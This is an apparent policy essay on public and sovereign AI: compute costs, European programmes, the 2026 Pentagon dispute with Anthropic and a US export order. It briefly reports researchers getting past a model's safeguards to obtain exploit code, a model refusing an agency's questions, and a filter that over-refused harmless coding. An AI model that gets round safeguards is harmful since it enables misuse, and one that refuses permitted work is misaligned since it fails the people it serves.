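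Neither example is quite fair, since private contractors built most of Healthcare.gov. But Apertus supports the prediction, since one friendly estimate put it about two years behind the frontier at launch. A government that insisted on frontier models would have to move much faster than any public model project has so far.

Pay is the second difficulty. Nighohossian notes that the government would have to hire from the same small group of engineers as the richest companies in history. Supporters of public labs disagree about how much to pay. EFAI's early plans promised competitive salaries, according to CFG, while Schneier and Sanders would put the staff of a nationalised lab on civil service pay and let those who object leave. Private labs have offered a few stars contracts worth $100 million, and one such contract would use up about a tenth of what EFAI's partners have pledged. EFAI can't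 outbid these labs, so it will have to attract people who care about open research or want to live in Europe. That may be enough to build a good laboratory, but it is a weak basis for overtaking Anthropic.

Nighohossian also expects politicians to fight over where the data centres go and to attach conditions, such as union labour or American-made equipment. The sites of Europe's AI factories suggest this is right. These pressures raise costs more than they threaten the whole idea.

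The third objection concerns free speech. Somebody has to decide which sources a model trusts and which values it expresses, and Nighohossian fears that the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times would carry different weight depending on who was president. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that government control of communications technology has historically endangered both free expression and innovation. He would rely on general taxes and regulations instead.

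Private labs make the same choices about sources and values, and most of them publish less about those choices than the Swiss do. But people can stop using a private model whose opinions they dislike, and no company can use tax inspectors or prosecutors against its critics. The danger from a public lab is greatest if a president can replace its director. A lab with several owner governments, fixed terms for its managers and a published charter would be much harder for a politician to control, and outsiders could test whether the model's answers had changed after an election. EFAI has the first of these protections. A US federal agency would have none of them unless Congress wrote them into law.

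Thierer also argues that markets discover which ideas work, and that political decisions would replace this process. This is a strong argument against the government owning the leading labs, but a weaker one against a public option that competes with them, because customers can still choose. The argument would be strong again if subsidies let the public model drive out private ones.

### Could a new lab speed up a race?

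Some people who worry about advanced AI object to any new frontier developer, whoever owns it, because more competitors may leave each lab with less time to test its models. Similarly, Belfield argues that other countries may see national projects as a threat and respond by racing.

CFG replies that a non-profit lab escapes the pressure to "release or perish" because it has no investors to satisfy and no market share to defend. This is convincing about the lab's own conduct, at least while the funding lasts. It is less convincing about the whole European programme, because SPRIND wants to create commercial competitors and EFAI's early planners intended to hand successful projects to private capital. President Emmanuel Macron told the Paris conference that Europe was in a race and wanted to win it.

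A lab with half of JUPITER's computing power won't make OpenAI hurry, but its ideas might have more effect than its models. If EFAI's researchers discovered a much more efficient way to train AI and published it as open science, the companies with the most chips would gain the most, and the frontier would move faster. Those companies employ many people who are looking for the same discovery, so the lab might bring it forward by only a few months. Still, this objection becomes more serious the more successful the lab is. The founders haven't written the licences yet, so they could still reduce the risk by publishing work on reliability at once and reviewing other results before release.

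Public ownership could also slow a race if it replaced competitors instead of adding one. Schneier and Sanders suggest that if the state owned both OpenAI and Anthropic, it could stop their competing training runs and decide how much training was worth its cost. Google and the Chinese labs would keep competing, though, so the effect would be limited.

### Could a state lab concentrate power?

Belfield gives as a reason to distrust a purely national project that a government controlling very capable AI might use it against its own citizens. Belfield also points to the secrecy of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its managers hid much of its funding in a secret account, and neither Congress as a whole nor the vice-president knew about it. Belfield expects allies and companies to demand information before they pay, which would make such secrecy harder.

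In the partnership's later stages, the remaining frontier projects would join it, and chip makers might sell their best products only to the partnership. The race would slow because almost no competitors would remain, but a single organisation, under one dominant government, would then control the most capable AI in the democratic world. Protecting it from foreign spies would require security clearances, travel restrictions and windowless offices, and Belfield acknowledges that such secrecy cuts off debate.

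A modest public lab among several private ones has the opposite effect, since it adds another independent organisation. The objection therefore applies mainly to a monopoly, and a law could address it by barring the public lab from exclusive rights to chips or data.

One part of the objection applies even to a small lab. Anthropic refused to let its models power fully autonomous weapons, and the American military could not simply order it to agree. A government with its own frontier model would not need a company's permission. Dependence on private suppliers is a nuisance to a tax office, but it can also let a company refuse uses of AI that many citizens would want refused. This protection is unreliable, because a less scrupulous company may take the contract and the executives who decide are unelected. Legal limits on what the government may do with AI would protect people better. A country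 that plans a public frontier lab for its security services should probably pass those limits first.

### Owning part of a lab

A government can also buy into an existing lab. Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a 50% public stake includes voting shares and equal representation on each board, so that the public could block harmful decisions. President Donald Trump said in June 2026 that the government might take stakes too (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). OpenAI has offered a 5% stake. Half the board could stop a release, while a 5% holder would profit from the company's growth with almost no say over its conduct.

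Sanders and Schneier think even a large stake would deepen the government's dependence. If Nvidia's value doubled, the value of the public's holding would double too, and the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. They suspect that AI billionaires tolerate the idea because they expect to gain more from favourable policy than they give up in shares.

Sanders and Schneier blame Norway's oil shares for its reluctance on climate policy, but the country also taxes oil profits at 78%, so its government would want a thriving oil industry even if it owned no shares. They prefer taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use, but a government that relied on that revenue would have a reason to welcome more data centres. A levy on the whole industry at least doesn't tie public finances to the share price of particular companies.

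Nationalisation after a crash would remove the private owners. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry, they should own it, unlike in the bailouts of 2008. Schneier and Sanders would divide OpenAI and Anthropic into national laboratories for research and utilities for running the models. A crash would answer Belfield's point about price by making the companies cheap to buy, but they would still be expensive to run. Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, doubled to cover a year, equals about 9% of the $200 billion that Congress spends annually on all research and development. Customers would still pay part of that, but a government that wanted to stay at the frontier would have to pay the rest every year.

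## Who can cut off supply: public control, national control and the disputes of 2026

A country that can't afford its own frontier lab has to consider who could cut off its access to another lab's models. Two disputes involving Anthropic in 2026 showed different ways supply can end. In the first, the company refused terms that the US Department of Defense demanded, and the department stopped using its models. A few months later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners, and allied governments lost access overnight.

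### Public AI and sovereign AI

Public AI is accountable to the public, while sovereign AI is under a country's control, whoever owns it. Americans can count Claude as sovereign AI because Anthropic, which makes it, is an American company bound by American law. It isn't public AI, since Anthropic's managers set the terms for using it.

State ownership alone doesn't make AI public either. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a University of Surrey paper on the limits of national AI capability, describes HUMAIN, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, which has more than $100 billion of planned investment. HUMAIN is hard to call public because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament that could hold it to account. It also works within American rules on technology, so it is only partly sovereign.

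Europe has the opposite case, AI that is public but not under national control. When a Portuguese university runs a model on LUMI, the public supercomputer in Finland, it relies on European states that govern the machine jointly, and Portugal can't keep it running alone. Switzerland's Apertus and Spain's ALIA are both public and under national control, except for the chips.

Public ownership protects a ministry from a supplier that refuses to serve it, while national control protects it from a foreign government's order to cut off supply.

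### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Claude was the first AI model that the Pentagon approved for its classified networks, and until early 2026 it was the only one there. Military staff used it to analyse intelligence, plan operations and write software. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million and excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

Anthropic's chief executive defended both exclusions in February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He pointed out that American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could assemble those scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might prove necessary one day but said that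 current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no human involved. Anthropic had offered to work with the department on the models' reliability, but the department did not accept.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026), it would not let a private vendor dictate how it used technology it had acquired. The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the government had evidence for two further complaints, that Claude had turned down questions from one agency's researchers and that the company had described a possible operation as a breach of its terms. Officials feared deaths if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Amodei had written that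 the company never objected to particular operations, which seems to conflict with the government's evidence.

Before the talks collapsed, the department threatened to remove Claude from its systems, label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence needs. Amodei noted that the last two threats contradict each other, because one treats Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

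On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and gave the military six months to phase out Claude. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon became public within hours. Anthropic received the formal letter about the label on 4 March. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the letter covered only work done directly under defence contracts. Anthropic never cut off the military, and Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition.

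The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth's order, and American forces used Claude in the campaign while officials were trying to remove it. Military Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor's chief executive who thought certifying a replacement could take 12 to 18 months. Some staff went back to searching data by hand in Excel, while others delayed, hoping the dispute would pass. Removal was especially difficult in Maven, the military's main platform for organising intelligence, because Palantir, the company that runs it, had built some of its workflows with Anthropic's coding tool.

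Replacing Claude took a little over seven months. In September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Claude and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He also said that some Maven users preferred the newer ChatGPT models. In October the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products altogether, but the BBC's sources said that Claude had still been in use the week before, including in operations against Iran (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, reprinted by MyJoyOnline).

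Palantir's technology chief said that replacing Anthropic's models at the Pentagon had no effect on operations, according to Stan (2026), in *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*. Both Palantir and the Pentagon have reason to describe the switch as smooth. A former defence official told the BBC that such systems "are not just plug and play". Still, the switch took about half the time the contractor had predicted. The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, together with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, according to Belfiore (2026), in *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*.

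The case is still in the courts. On 27 August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the label was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, though she accepted that the department was free to choose its supplier (MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes the order). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the Pentagon (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Hegseth had relied on two statutes, and the appeals court held that the one before it doesn't require a supplier to have bad motives, so both rulings can stand. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C.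 Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear it.

The dispute shows that a firm can refuse even the world's largest military customer, and that national control of an AI company doesn't give a government control over the company's terms. It also shows that a customer's dependence gives a supplier only limited political power. The Pentagon relied on Claude more than on any other model and was about to use it in a war, but the department still didn't give way.

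The Pentagon had other suppliers willing to accept its terms. If OpenAI, xAI and Google had insisted on the same two exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them or fall back on open-weight models. Michael said that relying on a single model had been a mistake and that the department now wanted several.

### The export order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable went on general sale with strong safeguards, while Mythos, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work.

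Three days later, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to stop every foreign national from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the department had sent the letter.

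Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had found a way round Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but the government let Fable return within three weeks.

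The legal method was new. Earlier American export controls had covered chips. A rule of January 2025 would have extended them to the weights of the most advanced closed models, but the Trump administration withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. American officials had not generally treated a foreigner's remote use of American software as an export. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the government can now withdraw a model from foreign users at any time by administrative order, and that customers' contracts usually give them no remedy.

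The government of Keir Starmer, then Britain's prime minister, spent the weekend lobbying the White House for an exemption, according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* attributes the widely repeated answer, "zero chance", to one unnamed source in the Telegraph, and says American officials expected any relaxation to apply worldwide. Britain got no exemption, although its AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

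The European Union also had to deal with the White House instead of the supplier. Only days before the order, ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, had been discussing access to Mythos with Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). President Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. Other politicians called for more support for Mistral, and Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool computing capacity with countries such as Britain, Canada and Singapore (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

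On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos to "certain trusted partners" (Fortune, 2026), and American organisations got it back first. The department lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests.

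Anthropic also agreed to work with the government on standards for releasing future models and to report malicious activity, according to the Commerce Secretary's letter, described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). It offered officials earlier access to important new models and a large allocation of compute for their tests. OpenAI, which had received no such order, limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners after talks with the government. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the repeated reversals, which left foreign governments with little idea of what to expect next.

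The practical damage was probably small. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses using the models in production had to stop mid-task, and a British member of parliament said that hospitals had lost Fable. But the models had been on sale for only three days, so few users can have come to depend on them, and most could switch to an older Claude model the same evening. An order against a model that offices had used for a year would have done much more harm.

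In this dispute, a state gave a company an order, and much of the burden fell on other states that had no say. The company objected but complied the same day. A European ministry would have lost access just as quickly even with a perfect contract and an excellent relationship with Anthropic.

### If the order had covered every American lab

If the Commerce Department had sent the same letter to every American lab, covering both old and new models, and had left it in force for years, some public AI services in Europe would have kept working. Which ones would have depended on which layers of their systems American companies control. The table shows what would happen if the government then extended the order to American cloud companies, and after that to chips and the software that runs them.

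| Public service | Order covers labs | Also covers cloud companies | Also covers chips and their software |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMRC's Copilot assistant | Stops | Stops | Stops |
| An open model that a ministry runs on Amazon's servers | Runs | Stops | Stops |
| Mistral's models on a French cloud, as in France's trial | Run | Run | Run until the machines age |
| The Bulgarian tax agency's assistant | Runs, without new versions of Gemma | Runs | Runs until the machines age |
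| Ticino's in-house translation service | Runs | Runs | Runs until the machines age |

If supply were restricted, a government would keep the weights it had already downloaded, but new copies could become harder to get. In July 2026, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta argued publicly that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep copies of the weights they have lawfully obtained, and machines to run them, because any download site may stop offering the weights.

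Whether those copies are good enough depends on the work. The order would make little difference to a translation office, but it would matter to a cyber-defence team. In July the British and American government testers compared Kimi K3, then the leading open-weight model, with closed models on a simulated attack against a company network. Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less from them than the scores suggest.

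Chips already installed would keep running if supply were cut off, so a government would be limited by how many it owns and who is already using them. If Britain used all 5,448 chips in Isambard-AI to run Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, it could run about 77 copies, but the researchers who now use the machine would have to stop. Few governments keep spare machines for running models, because they built their public computers mainly for research.

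In June, customers who used Fable through Amazon, Google or Microsoft lost access at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to Anthropic regardless of who resold the model. An order that applied only to the labs would not stop an open model running on Amazon's servers, but an order to Amazon would. The EU gets about 70% of its cloud computing from companies outside the bloc, according to official estimates that Nolan cites. A law that the European Commission proposed in June would apply a strong European sovereignty standard to only about 10% of cloud contracts.

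An embargo on replacement chips would hurt only gradually, as existing machines wore out. The United States already regulates how owners abroad use American chips. Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for the advanced AI chips they use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*.

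The rule as it stands could affect a state-owned data centre elsewhere in Asia that rents capacity to a Chinese lab, but not a European public supercomputer that serves local researchers. It also affects European ministries indirectly, through the open models they might fall back on, such as Moonshot's Kimi. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the gap between major Kimi releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips outside China.

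Owning the data centres doesn't solve this problem. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, indexed national AI projects and found that about 70% involve a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners are American. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the center concluded that a country that builds data centres to avoid relying on American cloud providers mostly shifts its dependence to another layer of American technology.

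A machine that stops receiving software updates still works, but nobody fixes new security flaws in the supplier's part of its software, and new models may not run on old versions. Anyone can maintain a copy of open-source tools such as PyTorch, but chip makers' own drivers are harder to replace. A government might therefore have problems from missing updates well before it ran short of chips, especially on machines connected to the internet.

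Developers can also use updates to keep some influence over customers that run their models on their own systems. Judge Lin found that Anthropic had no back door into the copies of Claude on national security systems, so it could not have switched them off remotely. The appeals judges worried instead about how Anthropic might design Claude to behave. A public office that runs open weights can refuse an update and keep the version it has tested.

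### Diversified supply instead of independence

No government in Europe could protect every layer alone. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips, the usual size for frontier work in 2026, costs $3–5 billion, and a one-gigawatt data centre close to $40 billion. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, so a determined state can always match the previous year's models. But Woodward and Rogoyski see no country outside the United States and China on a credible path to developing frontier models independently.

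*Sovereignty in the Age of AI* (January 2026), from the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank founded by the former British prime minister, takes a similar view. In Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the institute holds that most countries need some domestic compute for critical functions but have neither the means nor the need to copy frontier-scale capability. It expects states to fall behind mainly by failing to use AI that is already available. On this view, a government weakens itself if it spends its money on a national champion while its offices lack good tools.

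Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that states spread the risk. A state would run open or licensed models for its sensitive work on machines it controls, for tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. It would also adapt open models to its own language for a few million dollars each, pay for people who can test AI independently, share capacity with its neighbours, and negotiate guaranteed access to frontier AI.

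Using several suppliers protects a government against a company that refuses, as the Pentagon discovered, but not against an order from Washington if all the suppliers are American. Adding Chinese open models adds a dependence on Beijing, which could restrict future releases. A diversified supply therefore has to include at least one source that neither government controls. In Europe, that currently means Mistral or a public model, both of which are weaker than the best American products.

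Guarantees of access are the least convincing part of the plan. Britain is one of America's closest allies, yet its request failed in June. The United Arab Emirates secured favourable treatment, but in return for limits on its cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski themselves compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States could deny access to GPS in a crisis, and no assurance that it wouldn't was ever fully credible, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But this comparison, like the one with Airbus, makes independence look easier to achieve than it is, because frontier models become outdated so quickly.

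American companies would lose a great deal of foreign revenue if Washington cut off all their models, which is the best reason to think it won't. Cutting off Fable also meant losing foreign revenue, though much less, and Washington ordered it anyway.

Pooling capacity is more promising than a bilateral commitment because the partners depend on one another. A Portuguese ministry using a shared European service would still rely on machines in other countries, but those countries would rely on the same service, and any government that broke it up would lose its own access too.

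## How large a public programme must be for each purpose

A public programme needs several hundred chips to test private models, 1,000 to 9,000 to give a million civil servants an AI assistant, and around 8,000 to train a model about a year behind the best. A frontier lab needs more than 500,000, and no public programme has that many. Governments already own enough chips for the smaller purposes, though they mostly use them for research.

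### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Its researchers estimate each main designer's chip sales from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, then assign the chips to buyers. They compare chips by how many 8-bit calculations each is rated to do per second.

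Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* leaves out smuggled chips and sometimes credits a data centre to one company when outside investors own part of it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* doesn't subtract chips that owners have retired, and most of its estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5. The five companies' share is more reliable than the totals, because some of these errors raise or lower every owner's count together.

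A separate Epoch AI dataset lists AI supercomputers and records whether each owner is public or private. The private share of computing capacity rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The total capacity of government and university machines grew 1.8-fold a year, while companies' capacity grew 2.7-fold. If the remaining 20% were all public and both rates continued, the public share would fall to about 7% by 2028.

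The companies that own AI chips are often not the ones that use them. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five frontier developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. That leaves a lot of compute that a government could rent. But if those two labs' share is 20% and their compute keeps growing a third faster than the world's supply, they will use about 80% of the total within five years. Chip rental prices rose by about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and Epoch thinks the two labs are the most likely cause.

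### Putting Europe's programmes on the same scale

The 100 million chip-hours a year that states may give EFAI equal about 11,400 chips running continuously. Chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If each of EFAI's chips counts as one H100-equivalent, EFAI would have 0.06% of that total.

Newer chips would raise EFAI's share. Nvidia's GB200 counts as 2.53 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so the same hours on GB200s would be worth about 28,900 H100s, or 0.14% of the world total. But that total has grown too. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at 2.6-fold in a year, which would bring the total to about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. EFAI would have 0.06% of that even with the newer chips.

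The tender for Europe's gigafactories sets its minimums in H100-equivalents, so a site that installs newer chips needs fewer of them but doesn't get more computing power. The first phase adds up as follows:

- four medium sites with 25,000 each make 100,000
- three large sites with 40,000 each make 120,000
- all seven sites together make 220,000, or 1.1% of the 2025 total

After expansion, the seven sites would have at least 600,000, or 3% of the 2025 total. About 237,000 GB200s would be enough to reach that. But the first machines won't start running until the second half of 2028. By the end of that year, the 220,000 would be about 0.06% of the world total if the total kept growing 2.6-fold a year, or 0.14% if it only doubled each year.

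Private companies are already building on a much larger scale. Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than three times what all seven gigafactories would have after expansion. A fully expanded large gigafactory, with 100,000 H100-equivalents, would match the largest data centre in the world in September 2024. The largest data centre now, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

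A tax office, though, needs only enough computing for its own work, not a particular share of the world's chips. Epoch cites an August 2025 survey implying that long rentals cost $1.30 to $1.60 per H100-equivalent per hour. Prices have since risen 30%, which brings the upper figure to about $2, or roughly $17,500 a year for each H100-equivalent. A small buyer on a short contract would pay more. The table uses the $2 price for every purpose except the last, and all its thresholds are rough.

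| Purpose | H100-equivalents | Cost a year | Public programmes that are large enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing private models | 700 | $12 million | Isambard-AI, JUPITER |
| Assistants for a million staff | 870–8,700 | $15–150 million | Isambard-AI for light use, JUPITER for heavy use |
| Training a model a year behind the best | 8,000 | $140 million | JUPITER, and EFAI if states confirm their contribution |
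| Training at the frontier | 600,000 or more | $10 billion or more | None |
| Replacing half of Alphabet's investment | 2 million new ones each year | $100 billion | None |

### Testing private models

Testers need to run several copies of a large model at once, because a model that fails a task nine times may succeed on the tenth. Ten copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro, at seventy H100 chips each, need 700 chips in total and cost about $12 million a year. Isambard-AI has nearly eight times as many chips. Staff cost more than the chips, since a hundred specialists at about £145,000, the top salary that Britain's AI Security Institute has advertised, would cost £14.5 million a year before pensions.

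Tests of closed models depend on the developer's permission, and a bigger computer won't change that. A testing institute also gains little from the falling price of AI, because it always has to test the newest and most expensive models.

### Running the state's own services

OpenAI's chip use gives a rough idea of the computing power needed to serve many people. Epoch AI estimates that the company used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly half of them to serve around a billion users. That is about 870 per million users. Many of those users ask ChatGPT something only occasionally, while a civil servant might use an assistant all day. At ten times the average use, a million staff would need 8,700 H100-equivalents, costing about $150 per person per year. HMRC's planned 50,000 users would need about 435, enough to run six copies of Kimi.

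In its first phase, one medium gigafactory might give public bodies 8,300 H100-equivalents, almost enough to serve a million heavy users. Isambard-AI could serve about 600,000 today if its researchers stopped using it.

The cost of doing this work has been falling quickly. *The Plunging Price of Thought*, published in September 2026 by Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. According to Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, the estimate is based on five tests of mathematics, science and puzzle-solving. For each level of performance, it uses the cheapest model that could reach that level at each date, and counts everything the model generated on the way to an answer. In the first half of 2025, for example, one OpenAI model cost 30 cents a question to reach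 a certain score on a doctoral-level science test. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

A service that costs $150 million this year would cost about $12 million next year if the whole saving reached the ministry, but the real saving would be smaller because prices fall more slowly as an ability ages. On average, the price of a given level of performance falls by 66% a quarter when that level is new, but by 32% a quarter two years later. Over a year, the first rate makes the ability about 75 times cheaper and the second about five times cheaper. A letter-drafting assistant needs only fairly old abilities, so its bill would probably fall from $150 million to about $32 million.

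A ministry also has to keep changing models to get this saving. The estimate assumes a user who always picks the cheapest model that is good enough, and Emberson and Roodman acknowledge that real users don't. A ministry that kept the same model and only moved it to newer chips would get about 49% more performance per dollar each year, and its bill would fall to about $100 million. A public host that runs open models at cost may also have less to save than a commercial customer. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that prices may fall early on because developers charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

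The rate of decline also depends heavily on the test. *The Plunging Price of Thought* finds quarterly declines of 39–43% for games and 50–52% for mathematics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites another measurement in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only about threefold on another. Developers may train their models for well-known tests, so a cheap model with a high score could be worse at office work than it looks.

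Heavier use could offset some of the saving. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, send far more requests than chat assistants. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that the cost of running an agent-based process could rise more than fivefold by 2028. Still, a public service that needs the same abilities every year should need fewer chips each year. Of the five purposes, only public services clearly become easier to afford over time.

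### Keeping a fallback model

The cheapest fallback is to download an open-weight model. Such a model is three or four months behind the best closed ones on general tests and six to seven months behind on cybersecurity.

Training its own model costs a state much more, because the best models get more expensive to train every year. The computing used for the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Better chips offset part of that growth, so the cost has risen about 3.5-fold a year. These figures cover only the final run. Poleg estimates in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive known run cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023.

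A developer that follows the leaders pays much less. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure, that the computing needed for a given performance halves every eight months, means that it falls about 2.8-fold a year. A model that matches last year's best can therefore be trained with about a fourteenth of the computing in this year's best:

- last year's leading run used a fifth of the computing that this year's uses
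- repeating last year's result now takes 1/2.8 of that
- 5 × 2.8 = 14

If this year's leading training run costs $500 million, a run that ends up a year behind costs about $35 million, and one six months behind costs about $130 million. Developers also pay for experiments and failed runs. If those cost three times as much as the final run, the totals are about $140 million and $530 million, enough to rent 8,000 and 30,000 H100-equivalents for a year.

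Public teams will probably need more compute than leading labs to train an equally capable model, because the labs keep many of their methods secret. Judging by its electricity use, the first version of the Swiss model Apertus took about 9 million chip-hours, which would cost $18 million at $2 an hour. By one estimate, Apertus was two years behind the frontier, and a team as efficient as the leading labs could have trained a model that far behind for about $2.5 million. Strict Swiss data rules may explain part of the difference.

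EUROPA's prize of perhaps 16 million chip-hours is worth about $32 million. The European Commission has promised a model at the forefront, but that sum would pay for only one final training run of a model a year behind the best, with nothing left for experiments. EFAI's 100 million chip-hours would be worth about $200 million and could pay for a fallback model, but the lab has chosen to study other kinds of AI.

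Keeping a fallback only a year behind the leaders requires a growing budget. The leaders' costs rise 3.5-fold a year, so the cost of following them at a fixed distance rises at the same rate, from $140 million now to about $490 million next year and $6 billion in three years. A team with a constant budget would fall almost six months further behind every year. That may be acceptable for translation or drafting letters, but in cyber defence, where attackers also get better models, it would make the fallback nearly useless within a few years.

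### Training at the frontier

SpaceXAI had the least computing power of the five leading developers at the end of 2025, with about 615,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic had about 1.19 million and OpenAI 1.74 million. The estimates are uncertain, especially for Google DeepMind, which could have had between 1 million and 2.5 million. Even SpaceXAI's capacity would cost more than $10 billion a year to rent.

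All seven gigafactories, after expansion, would have about as much computing power as SpaceXAI had in 2025. A government would need to take over all of them to build a lab of that size, since public money will buy at most a third of their time. The lab would also be several years behind. Epoch expected OpenAI and Anthropic each to have about four times as much computing power by the end of 2026 as a year earlier. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in the whole of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. All the resources EFAI has announced would cover about ten days of spending at the third-quarter rate.

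A public lab could, however, repeat a recent frontier training run. The largest run that Epoch AI listed before its latest figures was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), and took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second at 8-bit precision. Assuming the chips average half that speed, the run would take about 140 million chip-hours. EFAI's yearly allocation wouldn't be enough on H100s, but on GB200s the run would finish in about seven months if the states put all the chips in one place.

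A frontier lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time, so it can try many ideas and keep the best. A public lab that uses seven months of its computing on a single run would lose all of that computing time if the run failed.

The falling cost of running models doesn't solve this problem. It lets everyone use last year's abilities cheaply, but the newest abilities are still expensive, so a follower that waits for prices to fall stays behind. Cheaper models also help the leaders. OpenAI's researchers use AI agents to write code, and in the autumn of 2026 the value of that use, at the prices customers pay, was doubling roughly every month. If the agents speed up research, the labs with the best models will also improve them fastest.

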